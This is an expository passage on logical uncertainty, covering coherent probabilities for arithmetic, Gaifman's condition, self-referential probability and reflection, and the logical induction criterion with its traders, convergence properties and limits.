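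We can obtain such probabilities by assigning weights to interpretations instead of drawing sentences. We list the sentences that are true in at least one permitted interpretation, choose an interpretation in which each is true, and give the nth interpretation the weight 1/2ⁿ. P(φ) is the total weight of the chosen interpretations in which φ is true. Every sentence on the list gets a positive probability, and Gaifman's condition holds because it holds in each interpretation. But a program cannot approach these values in the way it can approach Demski's.

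Mercier and colleagues show that coherent assignments for PA that satisfy Gaifman's condition are far from computable, because they give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. True Σ1 sentences have probability 1 because PA proves them. If a Σ1 sentence is false, PA refutes each of its instances, so Gaifman's condition gives it probability 0. True Π1 sentences are negations of false Σ1 sentences, so they have probability 1. The same argument then applies to sentences with one more alternation of "for every" and "there is", and so on.

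Such an assignment is not even definable in arithmetic, and the proof uses Gödel numbering. Suppose a formula defined, for each code ⌜φ⌝ and each n, a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of P(φ). Then a second formula could express "x is the code of a sentence, and for every n, the nth fraction for x is within 2⁻ⁿ of 1". The second formula would hold of exactly the codes of true sentences, but no formula defines truth in arithmetic. Any limit of a program's outputs is definable in arithmetic, so no program's outputs can converge to P.

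In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed a framework that adds observational predicates to arithmetic and gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. They knew that such an assignment cannot be defined on all sentences, so they required a definition only for quantifier-free sentences about particular observations, whose probabilities determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain no arithmetic apart from the numerals, so the definition does not cover the hypotheses for which the rich language was introduced. They also show that dropping Gaifman's condition isn't enough by itself, because the condition still follows if coherence is defined by truth in interpretations whose only objects are 0, 1, 2 and so on, instead of by provability.

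Hutter and colleagues defend idealised probabilities by arguing that results about infinite limits are usually easier to obtain and can then guide the search for finite methods. A finite method for arithmetic will have to give up Gaifman's condition, at least for some sentences.

### Believing every true Π1 sentence

A natural compromise is to require certainty only about true Π1 sentences. Con(T) is a Π1 sentence for every theory T whose proofs a program can check, so a reasoner that meets this requirement would come to believe in the consistency of every consistent theory of this kind. No single consistent theory of this kind proves all of these consistency statements.

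Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that the compromise has a serious drawback for Π2 sentences, which have the form "for every x there is a y such that", followed by a property that a bounded search can check. One example is the twin prime conjecture, that for every number there is a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. According to the abstract MIRI published with their report, if a computable process converges to certainty about true Π1 sentences and meets plausible coherence conditions, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

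The diagonal lemma gives a short proof. Suppose the outputs Pₜ of a program approach a coherent P that gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. Let D be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to

for every stage s there is a later stage t with Pₜ(⌜D⌝) < 0.01.

D is equivalent to a Π2 sentence because we can compute each Pₜ(⌜D⌝). Suppose D is false. Then there is a stage s after which Pₜ(⌜D⌝) is always at least 0.01, so P(D) is at least 0.01. But "after stage s, Pₜ(⌜D⌝) is always at least 0.01" is a true Π1 sentence, so it has probability 1. It implies ¬D, so ¬D also has probability 1 and P(D) = 0. This contradicts P(D) ≥ 0.01, so D is true. Pₜ(⌜D⌝) therefore falls below 0.01 infinitely often, and P(D) is at most 0.01.

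The argument also works with any smaller positive number in place of 0.01. It requires only two coherence properties: every consequence of a sentence with probability 1 also has probability 1, and P(D) is 0 if P(¬D) is 1. A reasoner whose probabilities a program can approximate in the limit must therefore either remain unsure of some true Π1 sentence forever or be almost certain that some true Π2 sentence is false. Demski's prior leaves Π1 sentences uncertain. The second option seems worse for an agent, because it uses probabilities to avoid being confidently wrong about questions it cannot settle.

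### Knowing one's own probabilities

If a reasoner knows its own probabilities, sentences that refer to their own probability can lead to contradictions. Add a symbol P for the reasoner's probabilities to the language of PA, and let G be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1/2. Suppose the reasoner always knows whether a probability is below 1/2. If P(G) is below 1/2, the reasoner is certain of this and therefore of G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is at least 1/2, the reasoner is certain of that and therefore of ¬G, so P(G) = 0, which is also a contradiction.

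In 2013 Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a weaker requirement that a coherent assignment can meet. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result, which became known under the title *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Their reflection principle says that for every sentence φ, including those that contain P, and all fractions a and b:

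if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The reasoner then knows each of its probabilities to any finite precision, but may not know the exact value. If P(G) were below 1/2, the principle would again make the reasoner certain of G, and if P(G) were above 1/2, certain of ¬G. Each result contradicts its assumption, so P(G) is exactly 1/2. The reasoner is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it gives probability 1/2 to the claim that P(G) is below 1/2. The principle's inequalities must be strict, because the contradiction would return if P(G) ≥ 1/2 made the reasoner certain that P(G) ≥ 1/2.

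Some of the reasoner's beliefs about itself are still false. Let J be equivalent to P(⌜J⌝) < 1. If P(J) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore of J, so P(J) must be 1. The reasoner is therefore certain of J, and so falsely certain that P(J) is less than 1. It is also certain that P(J) is greater than 0.999, 0.9999, and so on. These beliefs are consistent because, in a structure with nonstandard numbers, P(J) can be less than 1 by an amount smaller than any ordinary positive fraction.

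MIRI called the result a "loophole" in the theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, and said it seemed to give the first definition of truth expressive enough for reflective reasoning. The reasoner gets a symbol for its own probabilities, rather than an exact truth predicate, and can apply it to any sentence, including sentences about those probabilities. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* takes another approach, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences have no precise probability. For such a sentence, the theory may establish only that its probability is between 0 and 1, inclusive.

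Christiano and his colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable P exists. They match each coherent assignment P with the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to all the correct strict bounds on P. The theorem guarantees that some P is matched with itself, so it gives probability 1 to the correct strict bounds on its own values. The proof does not show how to calculate P. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later replaced the extra symbol with a formula of the original language that defines the assignment, and found an assignment whose values a program can approach in the limit. No coherent assignment for PA can be more computable than that, so by this measure, requiring reflection as well as coherence does not make an assignment harder to compute. Reflection does not give a reasoner grounds to trust its probabilities, since it can know that it gives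 many sentences probability 0.9 even if most of them are false.

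## Logical induction: probabilities that improve as theorems are proved

No program computes a coherent assignment of probabilities to arithmetical sentences, but a program can approach one by revising its probabilities day by day. Demski's prior can do this, although it may give a theorem a low probability until a proof is found. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted probabilities that become reasonable well before proofs are found. They treat the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. They require that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss. They call a sequence of prices that meets this requirement a logical inductor.

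### Theorems, prices and traders

A deductive process is a program that outputs a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws one. In the standard example, on day n it outputs every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) that has a proof of at most n characters. A market is a program that gives every sentence a rational price from 0 to 1 each day.

Traders hold shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet, so we need a way to value those shares. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that respects "not", "and" and "or". A world is plausible on day n if it assigns "true" to every sentence that the deductive process has output so far. A plausible world can still conflict with arithmetic. For example, it might make both "the program outputs 0 on input 7" and "the program outputs 1 on input 7" true, until the process outputs theorems that exclude this. A program can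 use a truth table to check plausibility for any finite set of sentences, but no program can decide consistency with PA.

A trader is a program that takes n and outputs a trading strategy for day n, in time polynomial in n. For each of finitely many sentences, the strategy contains a formula that calculates how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including day n. The formulas can use addition, multiplication, maximums and a restricted form of division, so small changes in prices lead to small changes in orders. For example, a strategy might buy the cheaper of φ and ¬¬φ and sell the other, trading a number of shares equal to the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 10 cents less, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of ¬¬φ. It gains one cent in every plausible world, because the two sentences always have the same truth value.

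A trader exploits the market if the value of its cash and shares, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the price of 1 + 1 = 2 is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Until the process outputs the sentence, the shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, but the trader can lose at most 50 cents for each day so far. From then on, every share is worth a dollar in all plausible worlds, and the trader gains 50 cents a day without limit.

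A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves φ ∨ ψ but neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost five dollars. Once the process outputs φ ∨ ψ, the shares are worth at least ten dollars in every plausible world. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

The logical induction criterion requires that no polynomial-time trader exploit the market. It weakens a requirement that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to argue for the rules of probability, that a reasoner should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money (a "Dutch book"). A bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the reasoner doesn't can offer such bets, so only a logically omniscient reasoner can avoid them all. The logical induction criterion allows the reasoner to lose a limited amount to each polynomial-time trader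 and an unlimited amount to slower ones.

### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

The orders on day n depend on that day's prices, and the prices have to take the orders into account. For a single trader and a single sentence, continuity removes this circularity. Suppose the trader orders 3 × (0.6 − p) shares at price p, where a negative order means selling. At a price of 0.6 it orders nothing, so it cannot profit. If a trader buys at every price, we set the price to 1, because a share that costs a dollar can never gain value. But if a trader could buy one share at any price below 0.5 and sell one share at any price of 0.5 or above, every price would leave it a chance to profit.

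For several sentences, we take a list of prices and add to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, counting sales as negative. We replace results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. This operation is a continuous map from a cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader pays a full dollar for each share it buys and receives nothing for each share it sells, so the trade makes no profit in any world.

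The fixed point may contain irrational prices, so the program uses an approximation. It tries lists of fractions until it finds one at which the day's trade gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in every world. Such a list exists because the gain varies continuously with the prices, and the program can test each list because only finitely many sentences affect the gain. Over all days, the trader gains less than a dollar.

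The construction combines all polynomial-time traders into one. A program can list them by pairing every program with every polynomial and stopping any run that exceeds its polynomial time limit. Some of these traders risk unlimited losses, so the construction runs the kth trader with every positive whole-dollar budget b, scaling down any order that could push its losses above b in a plausible world. The combined trader carries out the orders of trader k with budget b at 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ of their size. Only the first n traders take part on day n, which keeps the calculation finite.

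The combined trader can lose at most two dollars, the sum of b/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ over all k and b. If some polynomial-time trader exploited the market, it would do so within some budget. The combined trader would then receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains, minus at most two dollars, so it would exploit the market too. But the program sets prices that keep the combined trader's gains below one dollar, so no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. This gives a computable logical inductor for every deductive process.

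### Ahead of the proofs

The price of each sentence converges. If it kept falling below 0.4 and then rising above 0.6, for example, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying a share each time it was low and selling it each time it was high, without ever holding more than one share. By similar arguments, the limits are coherent for PA. This result and those that follow assume that PA is consistent.

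Logical induction improves on Demski's prior in its prices at finite times. The basic result is called provability induction. If some program can write down the nth theorem φₙ of a sequence in time polynomial in n, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For refutable sentences generated the same way, the price tends to 0.

To see why, suppose the price of φₙ on day n is below 0.9 for infinitely many n. A trader can buy one share on such a day, wait until the process outputs the sentence, and then look for the next such day. It gains at least 10 cents each time and never risks more than a dollar at once, so it exploits the market. The same argument works for any threshold below 1.

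For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. For each particular n, PA can prove "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" by tracing the program's run. This sentence is easy to write down even if the run is very long. The probability assigned to the nth sentence on day n therefore tends to 1 as n grows, even if the deductive process will not output that sentence until much later.

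A "day" is a step in the construction and can involve a great deal of computation. The inductor described above has to generate every theorem with a proof of up to n characters before it can calculate its prices on day n. But its running time on day n is a computable function of n, and provability induction also covers theorems whose proofs take far longer than that to find. The inductor can therefore assign a theorem high probability before its proof is found, measured in computing time as well as in days.

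Provability induction does not determine the price of "the output on input n is 0", because this sentence may be true for some n and false for others. But exactly one of the sentences for 0, 1 and 2 is true for each n, and the sum of their prices on day n tends to 1. If the sum exceeded 1 by a fixed amount on infinitely many days, a trader could sell one share of each on those days and pay out only one dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same for any linear inequality between truth values that a polynomial-time program can generate.

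When a sequence of sentences has no pattern that traders can exploit, prices approach the frequency with which the sentences are true. An example is the sequence of sentences "digit number A(n, n) of π is a 7", where A is the Ackermann function. If no trader can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.1. Nobody has proved that the digits of π meet this condition. The price of each individual sentence still goes to 0 or 1 eventually, when the process settles it.

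Prices are also calibrated, within limits. Among the sentences φₙ priced at about 0.8 on day n, if the proportion that are true settles, it settles at about 0.8. But the proportion may never settle. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, …, and an unpredictable digit of π determines whether each cluster is entirely true or entirely false. A price of 0.5 is reasonable for each sentence. But after a cluster of a billion true sentences, at least nine-tenths of all the sentences priced at 0.5 have turned out true, and the next false cluster will lower that proportion to about a tenth or less.

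### Consistency up to a limit

Provability induction applies to claims about proofs because Gödel numbering turns these claims into arithmetical sentences. For a theory T whose proofs a program can check, let Con(T, m) be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction in T has m or fewer symbols". If T is consistent, PA proves Con(T, m) for each particular m, since there are only finitely many strings to check.

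Now let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. We can write down Con(T, f(n)) without calculating f(n), so these sentences form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, and the logical inductor's probability for Con(T, f(n)) on day n tends to 1. The result covers PA and stronger theories, such as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with choice (ZFC), which proves that PA is consistent. PA only has to carry out the finite checks, so it does not need to prove ZFC consistent.

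Garrabrant and colleagues concede that these results are unimpressive on their own. A program that treats every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction would do equally well, but it would be wrong about an inconsistent theory until it found the contradiction. By contrast, if a polynomial-time program generates a sequence of inconsistent theories, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are very long. This follows from provability induction too, because "T is inconsistent" is a Σ1 sentence, and PA proves every true Σ1 sentence.

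The theorem requires every theory in the sequence to be inconsistent. If the sequence mixes consistent and inconsistent theories in a way that no efficient method can separate, the theorem does not guarantee that the inductor will tell them apart in a timely manner.

### Why full consistency stays uncertain

Con(PA) is the sentence "for every m, Con(PA, m)". If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes Con(PA). The limiting probability of such sentences is strictly between 0 and 1, a property called non-dogmatism.

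The proof uses a trader that starts with one dollar. Suppose PA does not refute φ, but the price of φ tends to 0. The trader buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending less than a dollar in total. Since PA does not refute φ, there is always a plausible world in which φ is true, and in that world k shares are worth k dollars. The possible value of the trader's holdings therefore grows without limit while its possible loss stays below a dollar, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor cannot be exploited this way, so the price cannot tend to 0. Similarly, the price cannot tend to 1 unless PA proves φ, because a trader could then exploit the market by selling φ at prices ever closer to a dollar.

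For every computable f, the probability of "PA has no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols" tends to 1 as n grows, but the probability of Con(PA) stays below a fixed number less than 1. The theorems that the process outputs never rule out structures in which a nonstandard number codes a proof of a contradiction, because they are true in those structures too. A logical inductor therefore fails Gaifman's condition. Sawin and Demski's result does not apply to it, because its probability for the true Π1 sentence Con(PA) does not tend to 1.

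This doubt allows the inductor to adopt new axioms. We can define the price of φ given ψ as the price of φ ∧ ψ divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. These prices form a logical inductor for PA with ψ as an extra axiom. So we could condition on Con(PA) or its negation, and every theorem in this section that holds for an arbitrary theory would hold for the new prices.

The limiting price of a sentence also has a lower bound that depends on the sentence's complexity. If PA does not refute φ, the limit is at least C/2ᵏ, where k is the length of the shortest program that produces φ and C is a positive constant. A similar guarantee holds for infinite sets of axioms. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor that starts from pure logic gives every finite conjunction of ZFC's axioms a limiting price above the same positive number. If it instead gave each axiom an independent probability of one half, the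 price of the first n axioms together would be 1/2ⁿ, which tends to 0.

### Programs that halt and programs that do not

The results about halting follow the same pattern. Suppose a polynomial-time program generates a list of programs and inputs, one pair for each n.

| Every pair on the list | Sentence | Its price on day n |
|---|---|---|
| halts | "the nth program halts on the nth input" | tends to 1 |
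| fails to halt, and PA proves this | the same sentence | tends to 0 |
| fails to halt, whether or not PA proves this | "it halts within f(n) steps", for a computable f | tends to 0 |

The programs can be arbitrarily slow, since only writing them down has to be quick. In each row, PA proves or refutes the sentences, so provability induction applies.

A logical inductor does not solve the halting problem. If a program never halts but PA cannot prove this, the limiting price of "it halts" is greater than 0. The result in the last row is still useful for such programs, because the inductor becomes confident that they will not halt within any number of steps that a computable function can specify. It may be similarly doubtful about a program that does halt but takes an extremely long time.

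### A sentence about its own price

The market is computable, so PA has a formula that represents its prices. Sentences can therefore mention the price of a sentence on a given day, and the diagonal lemma gives sentences that mention their own. For each n, let χₙ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to

the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8.

Suppose the price of χₙ on day n is 0.7. Then χₙ is true, and a trader that buys a share for 70 cents will see it become worth a dollar once the process has traced the calculation of that day's prices. If the price is 0.9, χₙ is false, and a trader that sells a share for 90 cents will never have to pay anything. If the price were at most 0.7 or at least 0.9 on infinitely many days, one of these traders would exploit the market. The same argument works for any other fixed distance from 0.8, so the price of χₙ on day n tends to 0.8.

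Each χₙ is still either true or false. It is true at a price of 0.7999, where a buyer would gain about 20 cents, and false at 0.8001, where a seller would gain about 80 cents. To profit from this, a trader would have to switch from buying to selling within a tiny range of prices. Traders' orders change continuously with the price, so for any given order there is a range too narrow for it to exploit. As n grows, the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ keeps returning to 80 per cent, although it need not settle there. At that proportion, buying at a price of about 0.8 breaks even, since four gains of 20 cents balance one loss of 80 cents.

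A general theorem describes the prices an inductor gives to sentences about its own current prices. It applies to any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ and any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink towards 0. If the price of φₙ on day n is between a and b, and more than δₙ away from both, then the price of the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is between a and b" is close to 1. If the price of φₙ is outside that range by more than δₙ, the price of that sentence is close to 0. The errors shrink to 0 as n grows. The theorem does not cover prices within the margin, and the price of χₙ ends up there. The theorem resembles the reflection principle of Christiano and his colleagues, but here a program can calculate the probabilities.

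### Trust in later prices

An inductor also assigns prices to sentences about its own later prices. On day n, its expected value for a quantity X between 0 and 1, such as a price it has not yet calculated, is the average of its prices for the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", ..., "X > (n − 1)/n". Let f(n) be a later day, where f is computable in time polynomial in f(n). For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, the difference between the price of φₙ on day n and the inductor's expected value, also on day n, for the price of φₙ on day f(n) tends to 0. In the limit, the current price therefore already reflects any rise or fall that the inductor expects on average.

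The self-trust theorem concerns what the inductor believes about φₙ in the cases where its later price is high. Let w be a weight that depends on the price of φₙ on day f(n). It is 0 if that price is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δₙ, and rises in a straight line in between. Write E for expected value on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

E(φₙ × w) ≥ p × E(w) − an error that tends to 0.

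Roughly, conditional on its giving φₙ a probability above 0.95 on day f(n), the inductor now gives φₙ a probability of at least about 0.95, even if φₙ's current unconditional probability is low. This follows from dividing both sides of the inequality by E(w). If the inductor currently assigns a very low probability to the condition being met, E(w) may be smaller than the error, and the inequality guarantees nothing.

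The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold in place of the gradual weight. Let φₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day f(n) is below 0.8". If the later price is 0.8 or more, φₙ is false, so its probability given that price should be 0, not 0.8. With the gradual weight and p = 0.8, w is positive only when φₙ is false, so the left side of the inequality is close to 0. The theorem then implies that E(w) is also close to 0, so the inductor assigns little probability to the later price being noticeably above 0.8. With p = 0.7, the weight is almost certain to be 1, and the inequality holds because φₙ has a price of about 0.8.

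### Why this does not contradict Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem limits which sentences of the form "if PA proves P, then P" PA can prove, but the self-trust theorem does not require PA to prove any of them. The self-trust theorem compares two expected values that the inductor calculates from its prices, and it allows for an error.

The inductor's probabilities for the soundness statements □P → P do not all tend to 1 either. By non-dogmatism, the probability of □P → P can tend to 1 only if PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem PA then proves P. The limiting probability of □P → P is therefore below 1 for every P that PA does not prove. When P is 0=S0, this is the earlier result about Con(PA).

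We can also try to repeat the proof of Löb's theorem with "has a price of at least 0.8 on day n" in place of "is provable". Let P be 0=S0. The sentence L in the proof becomes "if my price on day n is at least 0.8, then 0=S0". Since 0=S0 is false, PA proves that L is equivalent to "my price on day n is below 0.8", which is the sentence χₙ.

Löb's proof uses the third derivability condition, D3, to get from "L is provable" to "it is provable that L is provable". The corresponding step here is that if L has a price of at least 0.8, then the sentence stating this also has a high price. The theorem about current prices supports this step only when the price of L exceeds 0.8 by more than δₙ. For large n, the price never exceeds 0.8 by that much. If it did, the inductor would assign a price near 1 to the sentence stating that L's price is at least 0.8. That sentence implies that L is false, so the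 price of L would have to be near 0. The price of L instead stays near 0.8, within the margin where the step is unavailable, so the argument does not yield a proof of 0=S0.

The second condition, D2, is weaker for prices too. If A and A → B are both provable, so is B. But if each has probability 0.8, coherence only guarantees that B has probability at least 0.6. An agent that relies on high prices through many steps of reasoning has to keep track of this loss.

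### What the criterion leaves unconstrained

Almost all these guarantees concern what happens as n grows, and they do not limit how wrong the price of a particular sentence can be on a particular day. If we change all of a logical inductor's day 23 prices to 0, the result is still a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a finite amount from one day's mistakes and exploitation requires unlimited gains. The same holds for the first million days, so a market can meet the criterion even if its prices are nonsense for the whole time anyone uses it.

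No program can calculate how long to wait for a price to get close to its limit, even if its answers only have to be right for theorems. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence φ and any distance, a day after which the price of φ stays within that distance of 1 if φ is a theorem. We could then decide provability in PA, which no program can do, by searching for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a day on which the price broke one of these bounds. If φ is not a theorem, there is such a day, because the limiting price is below 1.

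The construction is also far too slow to use. It finds each day's prices by trying lists of fractions one after another. With only ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are 101¹⁰ (about 10²⁰) lists, and the program has to check each one against up to 1,024 worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues say they designed the algorithm to make the theory clear, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". If the definition allowed only traders that run in time n², for example, an inductor could be faster but would miss patterns that take longer to detect. How the running time trades off against the speed of convergence remains an open question.

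Another limit is that the algorithm cannot concentrate its computation on the one sentence that a decision depends on. Savage's bettor, by contrast, has to decide whether a remote digit of π is worth calculating.

The criterion also does not determine what an agent should expect from an action it is certain not to take. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the price of "I take 10" is 0. The definition of conditional prices then sets the price of every sentence given "I take 10" to 1, including both "I get 10" and "I get 0". Garrabrant and colleagues adopt this definition for convenience and regard such questions as unresolved.

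"Logical Induction" defends its criterion by the properties that follow from it. The paper lists seventeen properties from the literature that a good reasoner about logic might have. Its algorithm was designed to meet only two of them, computability and resistance to efficient traders, but ten others follow, including calibration, non-dogmatism and self-trust. Some of these hold only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly. Gaifman's condition, one of the remaining properties, cannot be met by any algorithm that is both computable in the limit and coherent.

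In 2026 Levine connected logical induction with programs that read each other's source code. FairBot's search for a proof that its opponent cooperates either succeeds within its budget or fails. A logical inductor would give FairBot a probability that its opponent cooperates while the search is still running. If an efficient program generates a sequence of opponents that all provably cooperate, the probability assigned on day n to the nth opponent cooperating tends to 1 as n grows, but there is no such guarantee for a single opponent on a given day.

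An opponent can also base its choice on the price. Suppose the nth opponent calculates the price of its own cooperation on day n and cooperates exactly when this price is below 0.8. "The nth opponent cooperates" is then a sentence like χₙ, so its price on day n tends to 0.8. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a program that cooperates whenever the price is at least 0.75 would eventually cooperate with all these opponents. It would receive 2 from those that cooperate and 0 from those that defect. Whenever the proportion of cooperators is near 80 per cent, its average payoff is about 1.6, compared with 1 for mutual defection.
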